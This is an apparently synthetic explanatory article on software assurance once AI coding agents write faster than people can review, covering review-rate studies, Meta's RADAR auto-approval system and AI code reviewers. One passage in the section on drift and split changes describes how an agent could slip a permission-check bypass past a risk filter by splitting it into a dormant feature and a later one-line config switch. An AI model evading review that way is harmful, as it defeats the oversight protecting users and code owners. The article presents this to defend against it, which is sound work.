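# Software assurance and verification for systems that exceed human review capacity

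## Software assurance and the limits of human review

Software assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that software does what it should. It includes testing a payroll program before a company relies on it, inspecting flight-control code, proving mathematically that an encryption routine is correct, and monitoring a web service after its release. The everyday form in most companies is human review, in which a second person reads a programmer's edit and decides whether to accept it into the shared code. This depends on people being able to read code roughly as fast as others write it. In organisations that make heavy use of coding agents, which are AI models that use tools to write, run and revise code over many steps, code is now written faster than people can read it. Trained AI models pose a different problem because they contain no readable account of how they reach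 their answers.

### A small example

A function that returns the largest number in a list is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Here is one in Python, with a mistake in it:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function stores the largest number found so far in `best` and replaces it whenever it reaches a larger one. It returns 7 for the list 3, 7 and 2, but for −5 and −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list, because `best` starts at 0 and neither number is larger.

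A specification is a statement of what a program must do. For this function, it might be "return the largest number in the list". In formal logic it becomes a postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the code finishes: the result r is a member of the list, and x ≤ r for every x in the list. Verification means checking that the function meets its specification, which the version above does not. Validation means checking that the specification is what users need, and it can fail even when the function meets that specification. Suppose a weather station uses the function to find the day's highest temperature, and its sensor records 9999 whenever a reading is missing. On a day with a missing reading, a correct function will return 9999, which is useless as a temperature.

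A reviewer verifies the function by reading its six lines, and may or may not notice the starting value. A tester runs it on chosen inputs and compares each result with a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is right. For a short list, the oracle can be a person who can see the answer. If the tester tries only positive numbers, the fault stays hidden. The tester cannot try every possible input, because ten 32-bit integers can form 2^320 different lists, or about 2 × 10^96.

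A proof covers every list at once. The usual method is to find a condition that holds at each step of the loop. Here the condition is that after the function has looked at the first k numbers, `best` is one of them and none of them is larger. If `best` starts as the first number in the list, the condition holds at k = 1. If it holds at k, the next comparison makes it hold at k + 1, and at the end of the list the condition is the same as the postcondition. When a small program checks every step of such an argument, the result is a machine-checked proof. The argument fails at the start for the faulty version, because 0 need not be in the list. The repair also raises the question of what the function should do with an empty list, which has no first number. The original wording left this open, and somebody has to decide it, because reading the code more carefully will not settle it.

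### What reviewers do

Code review began as a formal procedure. Michael Fagan described it at IBM in 1976 as a sequence of planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), this process took up to three percent of a project's total effort. The procedure in NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* belongs to the same tradition. Reviewers look for possible defects, evaluate each one to find a solution, and track the solution until it is in the product.

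Most companies now use a lighter review process. An author proposes a single edit to the codebase, which many companies call a pull request or a diff. One or more colleagues read it when they have time and comment on particular lines, the author revises it, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. Google by default requires a "looks good to me" from only one reviewer. The author may then commit the change once all comments are resolved and the necessary approvals are in place.

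Modern code review may not be best at finding defects, the purpose people usually give for it. *The End of Code Review*, which argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection, cites two well-known studies. Bacchelli and Bird found that style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent dominate reviewers' comments, and Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft mostly do not catch deep logic errors. The paper is advocating a position, but engineers at Google describe a similar mixture. The example comments in *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) range from "typo!" to a question about whether a field can ever be empty, which may take real analysis to answer.

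Review also spreads knowledge of the code. Frömmgen and colleagues describe it as a teaching tool as well as a quality check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), one developer called reviewing "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Such understanding is hard to observe until it is lost. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors check it directly by questioning an AI research team, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. The team would compose its answers without AI help, and the auditors would pass the work only if at least one responsible person could answer for each important aspect.

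Human review also establishes responsibility, because an approval records that a named person other than the author looked at a change and let it through. Newman and colleagues note that the guidelines of Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, and of OWASP, a software security foundation, require human review of every change, partly for this reason. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) adds that people write more carefully when they know a colleague will read their work, and counts this among the functions of review. A tool that matched human reviewers at finding defects would therefore replace only part of what they do, and an organisation that stopped human review would need other ways to establish responsibility and encourage careful writing.

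### How well and how fast people read code

*Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports studies in which peer review caught between 31 and 93 percent of defects, with a median of around 60 percent. At the median, a program that entered review with 1,000 defects would leave with about 400. This seems to conflict with the claim that reviews do not find bugs, probably in part because "review" covers very different practices, from a prepared inspection to a quick look. Boehm and Basili list the number and type of reviews among the factors behind the spread.

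Inspectors find far fewer errors per line when they review faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) collects older measurements, including Russell's from 1991. Russell's inspectors found errors in 3.7 percent of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5 percent at 450, and 0.8 percent at 750.

Multiplying those figures shows that the inspectors found about 5.6 errors an hour at the slowest speed, 6.8 at the middle one and 6.0 at the fastest. Reading speed hardly changed how many errors they found in an hour, even though they covered five times as much code at the fastest speed as at the slowest. Three data points from 1991 are weak evidence, and other measurements in Panko's collection are less regular. But if a similar pattern holds in general, the number of defects an organisation finds through review depends mostly on the hours people spend on it, and reviewing more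 code in the same hours lowers the share of defects they catch.

Good programmers may differ from bad ones in reading speed as well as in skill, so studies of review speed need to account for ability. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, did so and found that review speed still made a significant difference. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and keep records of it. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

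In practice, reviewers often read faster. A study from a vendor of review tools, published by CM Crossroads, puts the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour and suggests that anyone reviewing more than 1,000 is probably not looking at the code at all. Inspectors in the case study in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) read about 630 lines an hour, but that count included blank lines and comments, and the inspectors focused on the parts their checklists pointed to and read the rest more quickly.

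Two hundred lines an hour is the best supported of these figures. All of them are based on code that people wrote, so they may overstate what a reviewer can do with AI-written code. Developers told Newman and colleagues about changes that passed their tests and fixed the immediate problem but caused damage elsewhere that only someone who knew the system well could have foreseen.

### Three ways to exceed review

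A system can be beyond human review for quite different reasons, and hiring more reviewers helps with only one of them.

Some properties cannot be checked by reading the code, such as whether a backup is usable. The backup program may look correct while the files it writes are worthless, because the disk filled up, nobody kept the encryption key, or the database has since changed its format. Someone has to restore a backup to find out. Timing faults are similar. If another part of a program adds numbers to the list while the `largest` function is still reading it, the answer may depend on which operation happens first, and it may be wrong once in a million runs. Boehm and Basili include such concurrency defects among those that people catch better by running the software than by reading it.

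Trained models have no logic that a reviewer can read. Suppose that instead of writing `largest`, someone trained a neural network on millions of lists, each labelled with its largest number. The result would be a file of numerical weights. A reviewer could read the training program and the short piece of code that applies the weights, but would find no comparison between numbers in the file. Even if the network made the same mistake on negative numbers, nothing in the file would correspond to the line `best = 0`, so the reviewer could not find the mistake by reading it.

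The remaining reason is size and pace. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, ported Bun to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a program of about 535,000 lines for running JavaScript. The table gives the time one person would need to read a program of that size once.

| Lines an hour | Basis for the speed | Hours | Forty-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
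| 200 | Effective rate in Kemerer and Paulk | 2,675 | 67 |
| 400 | Low end of the limit from CM Crossroads | 1,338 | 33 |
| 630 | Measured speed in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* | 849 | 21 |

Even these totals underestimate the time needed, since nobody reads code attentively for forty hours a week. Panko gives two hours as the usual limit for preparing and carrying out an inspection. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on review of any kind. At that pace, one careful reading at 200 lines an hour would take between five and nine years. To finish within the 11 days of the port, a company would need about 30 people reading eight hours a day, weekends included. Even if it could find them, each would read only a thirtieth of the program, and nobody would be responsible for faults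 that arise between two parts. If the older detection rates are any guide, a large share of the defects would remain.

A port is an extreme case because it replaces the whole codebase at once. Most software grows through thousands of small changes. A person could easily read any one of them, but reviewers can't keep up with them all, so changes queue for review.

### The gap between writing and reviewing

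Adams and colleagues report that over a year at Meta, the number of significant lines in each change that a human author brought into the codebase rose by 105.9 percent, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51 percent. They attribute more than 80 percent of the growth in changes to agentic AI. If the two increases apply to the same body of work, which the description leaves slightly unclear, each developer was submitting about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues use these figures to justify RADAR, Meta's system for accepting low-risk changes without a human reader, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but outside researchers have found a trend in the same direction elsewhere.

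The most detailed outside evidence comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized business software firm, covering 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted changes per engineer within twelve months. By the end of the period studied, the firm was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

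The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human review also became thinner. The share of all changes on which human reviewers wrote at least one comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share they approved without comment held steady at around half.

The median reviewer left comments on about three changes a month both before and after the surge, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is close to what one would expect from Russell's figures. Reviewers gave about as much real attention as before while the amount of code grew, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had become lazy. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since some changes need no comment, but it seems unlikely that the share needing none grew so quickly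 just as changes were getting larger.

How this feels from the reviewer's chair is the subject of the study by Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. They asked people to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted writing:

| Compared with before | More (%) | Less (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are too large | 60 | 13 |
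| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56 | 22 |
| Authors who cannot explain or justify a change | 49 | 26 |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47 | 19 |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40 | 26 |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20 | 47 |

The last row shows an improvement, which is perhaps unsurprising because AI models write descriptions so readily. The row on authors may matter most for assurance. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work lightly and a newcomer's closely. One interviewee said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because a reviewer can no longer tell how much of it the author has thought about. These are recollections and opinions, and only about 9 percent of the people the researchers contacted gave usable answers, so developers who were struggling with review may be over-represented. The records of He and colleagues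 do not have that weakness, and they support the same conclusion.

Review also takes authors' time, which estimates of reading time leave out. Frömmgen and colleagues report that authors at Google spend about 60 minutes of active work on average between sending a change for review and submitting it, and that this time grows almost in line with the number of comments. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023), in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, had already given the same figure, so it describes work before coding agents were common, but it still gives a rough idea of scale. The average active developer in the company that He and colleagues studied went from 21 changes a month to 44. At an hour each, getting changes through review would have gone from about half a working week per month to more than a full week, however quickly the code was written. The true figure could well be lower, since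 Google's changes and this company's may differ a lot and AI tools now answer some of the comments.

If checking is the slow step, writing code faster should increase finished software much less than it increases the amount of code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) distinguishes the rate at which candidate changes appear from the rate at which trustworthy changes reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured something close to this difference for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines written by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases (packaged versions of a program for others to use) by 20 percent. All generations of AI tools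 combined, including agents that work alone, raised commits (individual recorded edits) by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh human effort. How much one can stand in for the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. A simplified version shows what that implies. Let A be the supply of code, H the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and give the two equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

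Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When code (A) and human effort (H) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21. Unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because the term in A vanishes and the term in H remains. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several such stages, but the low elasticity would impose a ceiling with other weights too.

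The headline numbers make review's share of the ceiling look more certain than it is. The steepest drop, from 741 percent more lines to 65 percent more pull requests, occurs before review begins. Only the further drop to 20 percent more releases includes review, and it also includes integration and the decision whether to release. Demand may also play a part, since Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025 but no increase in total use of them. Their data come mainly from public projects and leave out most of the internal business software where review rules tend to be strictest.

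It is also unclear how much harm the decline in human review has done so far. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly while human review declined, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals do not capture undetected defects, outages, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years, and these problems would probably appear late.

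## Sorting changes by risk

People who cannot read every change can still read the ones most likely to do harm, if something else reliably picks those out. Some organisations use fixed rules. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a bot called Rubber Stamper that lets some changes skip code review: those to certain harmless kinds of file, clean reversals of earlier changes, and clean copies of a change between branches. By design, the bot never gives the separate approval required from code owners. Uber estimates the risk of each change to draw developers' attention to the dangerous ones, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) combines fixed rules with a learned risk score and an AI reviewer.

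### The route through RADAR

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change. Adams and colleagues write that it is most lenient with deterministic codemods, programs that make the same mechanical edit wherever it applies, such as moving code from an old interface to a new one. Engineers vet the program once, and its edits then skip the risk score and the AI review. Other codemods use a language model to write each edit, so the results vary and RADAR checks them one by one. It also checks each change from RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from "runbooks", which are prompts prepared for one type of task, such as removing dead code.

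To be eligible, a runbook must have caused no production incidents (serious faults in a live service) in the past 60 days. It also needs low rates of reversal and human rejection, and enough landed changes (Meta's term for changes that have entered the shared codebase) to judge its record. RADAR would block a runbook with a history of reversals even if its edits were identical to those of an eligible runbook. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code, and it excludes any with "test" in the name so that no agent alters the testing machinery unsupervised.

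To be eligible for RADAR, human authors must belong to an on-call rotation and have either a suitable job or more than ten changes in the past year. RADAR also excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, unfinished or previously rejected work, and changes that contain blocklisted phrases or touch blocklisted files.

An eligible change must then pass a threshold on its Diff Risk Score, a learned estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The thresholds are percentiles, so a 5 percent threshold admits only the 5 percent of changes scored as safest.

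| Source of the change | Passes the score if among the | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No score check | No |
| Runbook with an established safety record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other AI and automated sources | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Human author | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

The limits are tighter for people than for bots, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job, so its record is a fair guide to its next change, whereas an engineer's next change may be nothing like the last. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits. One loosened its threshold for bots so much that the score effectively stopped filtering changes, which left the decision to the AI reviewer.

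That reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. RADAR accepts a change only if every edit falls into a safe category, the model outputs a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10, and the automatic builds and tests are in an acceptable state. An approved bot change then waits for a set delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards, and a stricter second stage can waive that later review. Changes that fail go to a human reviewer.

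### What the risk score has learned

Meta used to freeze large parts of its codebase during holidays and other busy periods, and it built the score to let harmless changes through. Experts first listed the areas they considered risky. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked that method against past records and found that it would have held back 27.3 percent of changes and caught 38 percent of incidents. A fairly simple statistical model that held back the same number would have caught 60.8 percent. Its strongest predictor was whether the change touched a file that an earlier incident-causing change had modified. The next strongest were membership of a core service and the number of lines changed.

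A later version uses a language model that Meta trained on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused an incident. The model takes the title, the test plan and the code as input, and the score is the probability it gives to the "incident" label. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested the best model on about 181,000 changes from one part of the company, with 305 incidents among them. The 5 percent of changes with the highest scores accounted for 26.2 percent of the incidents, the top 10 percent for 42.3 percent, and the top half for 88.5 percent, which left about 35 incidents in the lower-scoring half.

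Peer review was standard at Meta when these changes landed, so any kind of fault that reviewers reliably caught would not appear as an incident in the training data. The model could therefore learn to rate changes with such faults as safe. This does little harm during a code freeze, when people have reviewed the changes anyway. But RADAR uses the score to help decide which changes can skip human review, so faults that reviewers used to catch may get through unless the AI reviewer or the tests catch them.

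In Mockus and colleagues' data, changes with more reviewers and better-tested code were more likely to cause incidents, probably because engineers already distrusted those parts of the system and took more care over them. Taken literally, the model implied that developers could lower their risk by dropping reviewers, so the team chose other predictors for the version it deployed.

### What RADAR's results show

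Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, reaching 25,000 reviews a day. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth that of other changes.

These are good results for the changes RADAR handles, but they do not isolate the effect of removing human review, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the paper's hypothetical example of how the score could be used, flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 10,000 changes cause incidents, the riskiest 1,000 contain 60 of them, a rate of 6 percent, and the other 9,000 contain 40, a rate of 0.44 percent. Selection alone makes the flagged group's incident rate 13.5 times that of the rest, without any change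 in how either group is reviewed.

The measured results in Abreu and colleagues are similar. The riskier half of changes had 7.7 times as many incidents as the safer half (88.5 divided by 11.5). RADAR's other filters should widen the gap, since they favour edits such as dead code removal and new comments. A fiftyfold difference is therefore not surprising, and it could hide some harm from removing human review. Suppose RADAR's changes would have caused incidents at one hundredth of the rate for other changes if humans had reviewed them. If removing review doubled that rate, the result would be the reported one fiftieth.

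The paper calculates both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not land. If every incident came from the landed changes, their incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, which is still low. The number of incidents was probably small too. One fiftieth of the 0.17 percent rate that Abreu and colleagues measured in 2023 would be about 18 incidents in 535,290 changes.

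A footnote contains more direct evidence. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or the experts' method.

The paper also provides little evidence of what happened when Meta relaxed a threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. It gives the approval rate after the relaxation, 60.31 percent, but not the rate before, and it reports reversals and incidents for all changes together instead of before and after. Its claim that the relaxation did not degrade safety may be right, but these figures cannot confirm it.

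The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time cannot fall by more than 100 percent. If the human-reviewed median was 330 percent longer than RADAR's, the reduction was about 77 percent; if it was 3.3 times as long, the reduction was about 70 percent. The other reported reduction, 35 percent in the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, is possible as written.

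### Comparable systems

A better comparison is between changes of roughly equal risk. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company uses a language model to label each change as high or low risk. Engineers can merge low-risk changes without human review, though they may still ask for it. Developers reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

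Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. This is true, but it is weak evidence that review had no effect. If review had no effect, both reversals would still fall in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time by chance. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have asked more often when a change worried them. The classifier wrongly marked 8 percent of security changes as low risk, although certain protected files require a human reviewer whatever the label. A correct label doesn't guarantee a good review either. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the classifier had marked as high risk and a person had then approved.

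Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves more than 19 percent of the customer-service software company's changes without a human reviewer. It also reports that developers reversed 0.53 percent of AI-written backend changes, against 5.39 percent of human-written ones. This comparison groups changes by who wrote them, so it doesn't show the effect of review. Agents drive over 93 percent of Intercom's changes, and the few that people still write by hand are probably unusual.

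*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) reports that at the backup company Rewind, people who reviewed the same changes as the AI reviewer agreed with about 99 percent of its approvals. This would be stronger evidence if human approval were hard to get, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything will agree with nearly every approval. Vercel, for example, found that people had approved more than half of its changes without a single comment.

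### Experiments and audits

Random assignment would remove the selection problem. Meta could take changes that pass all of RADAR's other checks and score close to the threshold, then randomly send half to a human reviewer and let the other half land automatically. Apart from chance differences, the two groups would then differ only in whether a human reviewed them. Changes near the threshold are the useful ones to test because a slightly stricter or looser rule would affect them.

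*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial at Meta on the riskiest 5 percent of code changes. The trial split 15,794 changes almost evenly into two groups. Changes in one group were assigned an extra reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to land a change without resolving the risk. Compared with the other group, this group received about 6 percent more comments, authors abandoned 13 percent more changes, and the time from publishing to landing rose by only 0.45 percent. The trial measured how people behaved and how the risk score moved, so it does not show whether the extra review prevented any incidents.

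Incidents are so rare among low-risk changes that they would make a poor main outcome for a trial of RADAR. At the rough rate estimated above, groups of 100,000 changes would each produce three or four incidents, too few to detect even a doubling of the rate. Reversals and later bug fixes are more common, but they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Human audits could find some of those. Auditors would read a random sample of automatically approved changes and record the defects they would have asked the author to fix. The sample has to be random because auditors who choose what to read tend to pick changes that look suspicious, which makes their results a poor guide to the rest. If RADAR sent the sampled changes to the ordinary review queue before they landed, without telling reviewers that it had approved them, reviewers would be more likely to read them with normal care.

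The time required looks manageable. A 1 percent sample of RADAR's landed changes would contain about 3,300. If each had 61 lines, the typical size at the company that He and colleagues studied, and reviewers read 200 lines an hour, the audit would take around 1,000 hours. Meta could sample more heavily near the threshold or in critical code and weight the results accordingly. Reviewers miss many defects, so the audit would give a lower bound on the number present, but Meta could use it to estimate how many defects human review would have caught.

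PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a plan for automatically approving some changes made by agents. The company, which sells software for responding to outages, sorts agents' work into fifty groups by type and impact. A group would qualify for automatic approval once people had approved enough of its changes without asking for revisions. PagerDuty has not yet let the system make merge decisions. It plans to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes, and suggests periodically returning a whole group to full review to check whether people still approve its changes without revisions.

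### Drift and split changes

Those plans respond to a problem that also affects RADAR. Once changes land without human review, human rejections stop accumulating. A low rejection rate helps a runbook qualify for automatic landing, but after it qualifies, the rate may stay low because few people review its changes. Reversals and incidents still provide evidence, though often later.

The score can also go out of date. Abreu and colleagues trained theirs on changes from January 2022 to May 2023, before coding agents wrote much of Meta's code, and they warn that it may need periodic retraining. Percentile thresholds make deterioration harder to see because they fix the share of changes that pass, whatever the actual risk. Mockus and colleagues set their cut-offs from three to six months of past changes. If the typical change became more dangerous over that time, a recalculated cut-off for the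 safest 50 percent would admit changes that the old one would have stopped.

Replacing the AI reviewer's model can change decisions overnight. Stark reports that the software company Ona treats a change of model as a material change to the approval policy and requires a senior manager's consent. Decisions can also drift more slowly, so when Rewind's engineers tell the AI reviewer to ignore a type of warning, that instruction expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

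Alarms for drift also need to be set at the right level. Vercel decided in advance to stop its experiment if developers reversed more than 5.1 percent of changes, three times the usual rate. That limit is very loose for low-risk changes, at about thirteen times the 0.39 percent reversal rate among those that people reviewed. The company's separate 1 percent threshold for unreviewed changes would give a much earlier warning.

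An author can also get a risky change past the filter by splitting it up. Fewer files and fewer lines generally mean a lower risk score, so several small changes may pass where one large one would not. Suppose an agent first adds an option to skip a permission check and leaves the option switched off. The system's behavior doesn't change, and Vercel, for example, treats new features that are switched off as low risk. A week later, a one-line change to a settings file turns the option on. Each change looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know about the other. The second may not go through the same filter. Meta (2025) describes configuration changes as another large source of incidents and says its models for scoring them are at an earlier stage.

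Even well-meaning developers can lower a change's risk score without making it safer. Intercom's AI reviewer refuses large changes and asks developers to split them, which the company values because small changes are easier to test and reverse. In the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, developers often reworked changes to bring them below the risk threshold. Some of that rework surely made the code safer, but a lower score alone is not enough to tell whether a change is safer or the model merely rates it as safer. North argues against using size as a measure of risk at all, since a twelve-line database change can lock a table of fifty million rows and take a service down, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless.

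One defence is to score changes together as well as separately. A system could combine everything that one author or agent changed in related files over the past few weeks, score the total as one change, and send it to a person if it crossed the threshold. This would catch the permission example only if the system identified the two files as related, and it would not help if different agents made the two changes for unrelated tasks.

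## AI models as code reviewers

The AI reviewer inside RADAR helps decide whether a change can land, but most AI reviewers only leave comments for the author, as a colleague would. One example is OpenAI's reviewer, which the company built on Codex, its family of coding models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it reviews every change inside OpenAI and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside changes a day.

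### How an AI reviewer works

The model receives the change, any instructions from the team, and access to the repository (the whole codebase and its history). It reads the edited lines, looks up the code that depends on them, identifies possible faults, and runs code to test for them where it can. Given the faulty `largest` function, it might identify the line `best = 0` as a possible fault, run the function on −5 and −2, and get 0 instead of −2. It could then search the repository for code that passes in negative numbers. If the weather station does so every winter, the model can report the faulty line, an input that triggers the fault, and the feature it breaks.

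Most earlier tools gave the model only the edited lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is faster, but it leaves out the weather station. Trębacz and colleagues had experienced engineers judge AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the edited lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved the results again.

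Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of the faults that it finds. If a change contains ten faults and four of a reviewer's eight comments each identify a different one, its precision is 50 percent and its recall is 40 percent. A reviewer that comments more freely usually has higher recall and lower precision. OpenAI's engineers can adjust this balance by instructing the model to report anything from only the most certain and critical faults to everything it finds.

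### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI gave up some recall for precision because it expected developers to bypass a noisy tool. Its rule is to favour comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fault would cause five hours of work if it reached users, an engineer needs 15 minutes to check an AI reviewer's comment, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing half an hour, through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 50 percent chance of being right then saves an expected 0.5 × 5 − 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 hours. A comment with a 10 percent chance loses an expected 0.2 hours, and the break-even point is just under 14 percent. A spelling mistake that would waste three minutes of someone's time is not worth reporting even if the comment is certain to be right, because checking it takes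 longer.

Checking a comment can take much more than 15 minutes. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) describes several comments that seemed wrong at first, and it took an hour of close study to see that they were right. If each check takes an hour, the break-even point in the example rises to about 27 percent.

OpenAI does not use the same reviewer when it trains a model to write code, partly because a false alarm in training interrupts nobody. The automated checks that score the model's attempts can therefore be oversensitive in order to miss fewer errors. They can also draw on extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a check may learn overcautious or stylised habits that frustrate its users.

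In use, the reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes that Codex wrote entirely on its own in the cloud. Authors edited the code after 46 percent of those comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes. The comments on AI-written code may have been wrong more often, or developers may have been less willing to act on comments about code they hadn't written. Neither figure measures precision, since authors can ignore a correct comment or let a coding agent act on a wrong one. Neither measures recall, which requires knowing what the reviewer missed.

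### Tests against known faults

Several benchmarks from 2026 start from already identified faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) collects 174 past changes to open-source Python projects, each of which introduced a fault that developers later fixed. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests. A coding agent revises the change according to the AI's review, and the review succeeds if the revised code passes. This is stricter than checking whether the AI noticed the problem. In one case, a person wanted to remove a text field's length limit, and Claude Code noticed the limit but failed the test because it suggested raising it.

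*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used 110 faulty functions written by an AI model. The functions had passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models judge one another's correct and incorrect implementations of the same requests. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) covers hardware designs. The review vendor Greptile also publishes results from a July 2026 leaderboard by Martian. The leaderboard counts how many of the developers' post-review fixes the tool had already suggested. Qodo, another vendor, points out that these fixes are only a proxy for the real faults.

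| Source | What the reviewer had to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Martian, reported by Greptile | Problems that developers fixed after review | 50% (OpenAI's reviewer) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% (all tools together) |
| Pereira and colleagues | One known fault in each change | About 33% (best systems) |
| Dong | Faults that had passed the visible tests | 11% in one reading, 30% in eight |
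| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | Wrong implementations of a request | 5–23% (seven lenient models) |
| *RTLReviewBench* | Bugs in single hardware modules | At least 96.5% (11 of 12 models) |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, and not all of them include the newest models. The strongest model that Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, and the faults in their study were probably harder than average to find because they had already got past whatever checks the projects used. But newer models still have the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, GPT-6 Astra was one of three strict reviewers that rejected between 41 and 58 percent of correct implementations. The lenient reviewers accepted most of the incorrect ones.

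A reviewer that rejects everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false alarm rate. Even on hardware, where the models missed little, they rejected correct modules 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. In Dong's test, the reviewer that caught 30 percent of faulty functions in eight readings also flagged 16 percent of correct ones. Adding an instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised recall by 30.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 20.7.

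Differences in how clearly the tasks defined correct behaviour probably explain part of the spread. Two AI raters examined the 57 faulty functions that none of Dong's first three groups of reviewers had flagged. They agreed that for 44 of them, the written specification did not determine the answer the hidden tests expected, just as the specification for `largest` did not cover an empty list.

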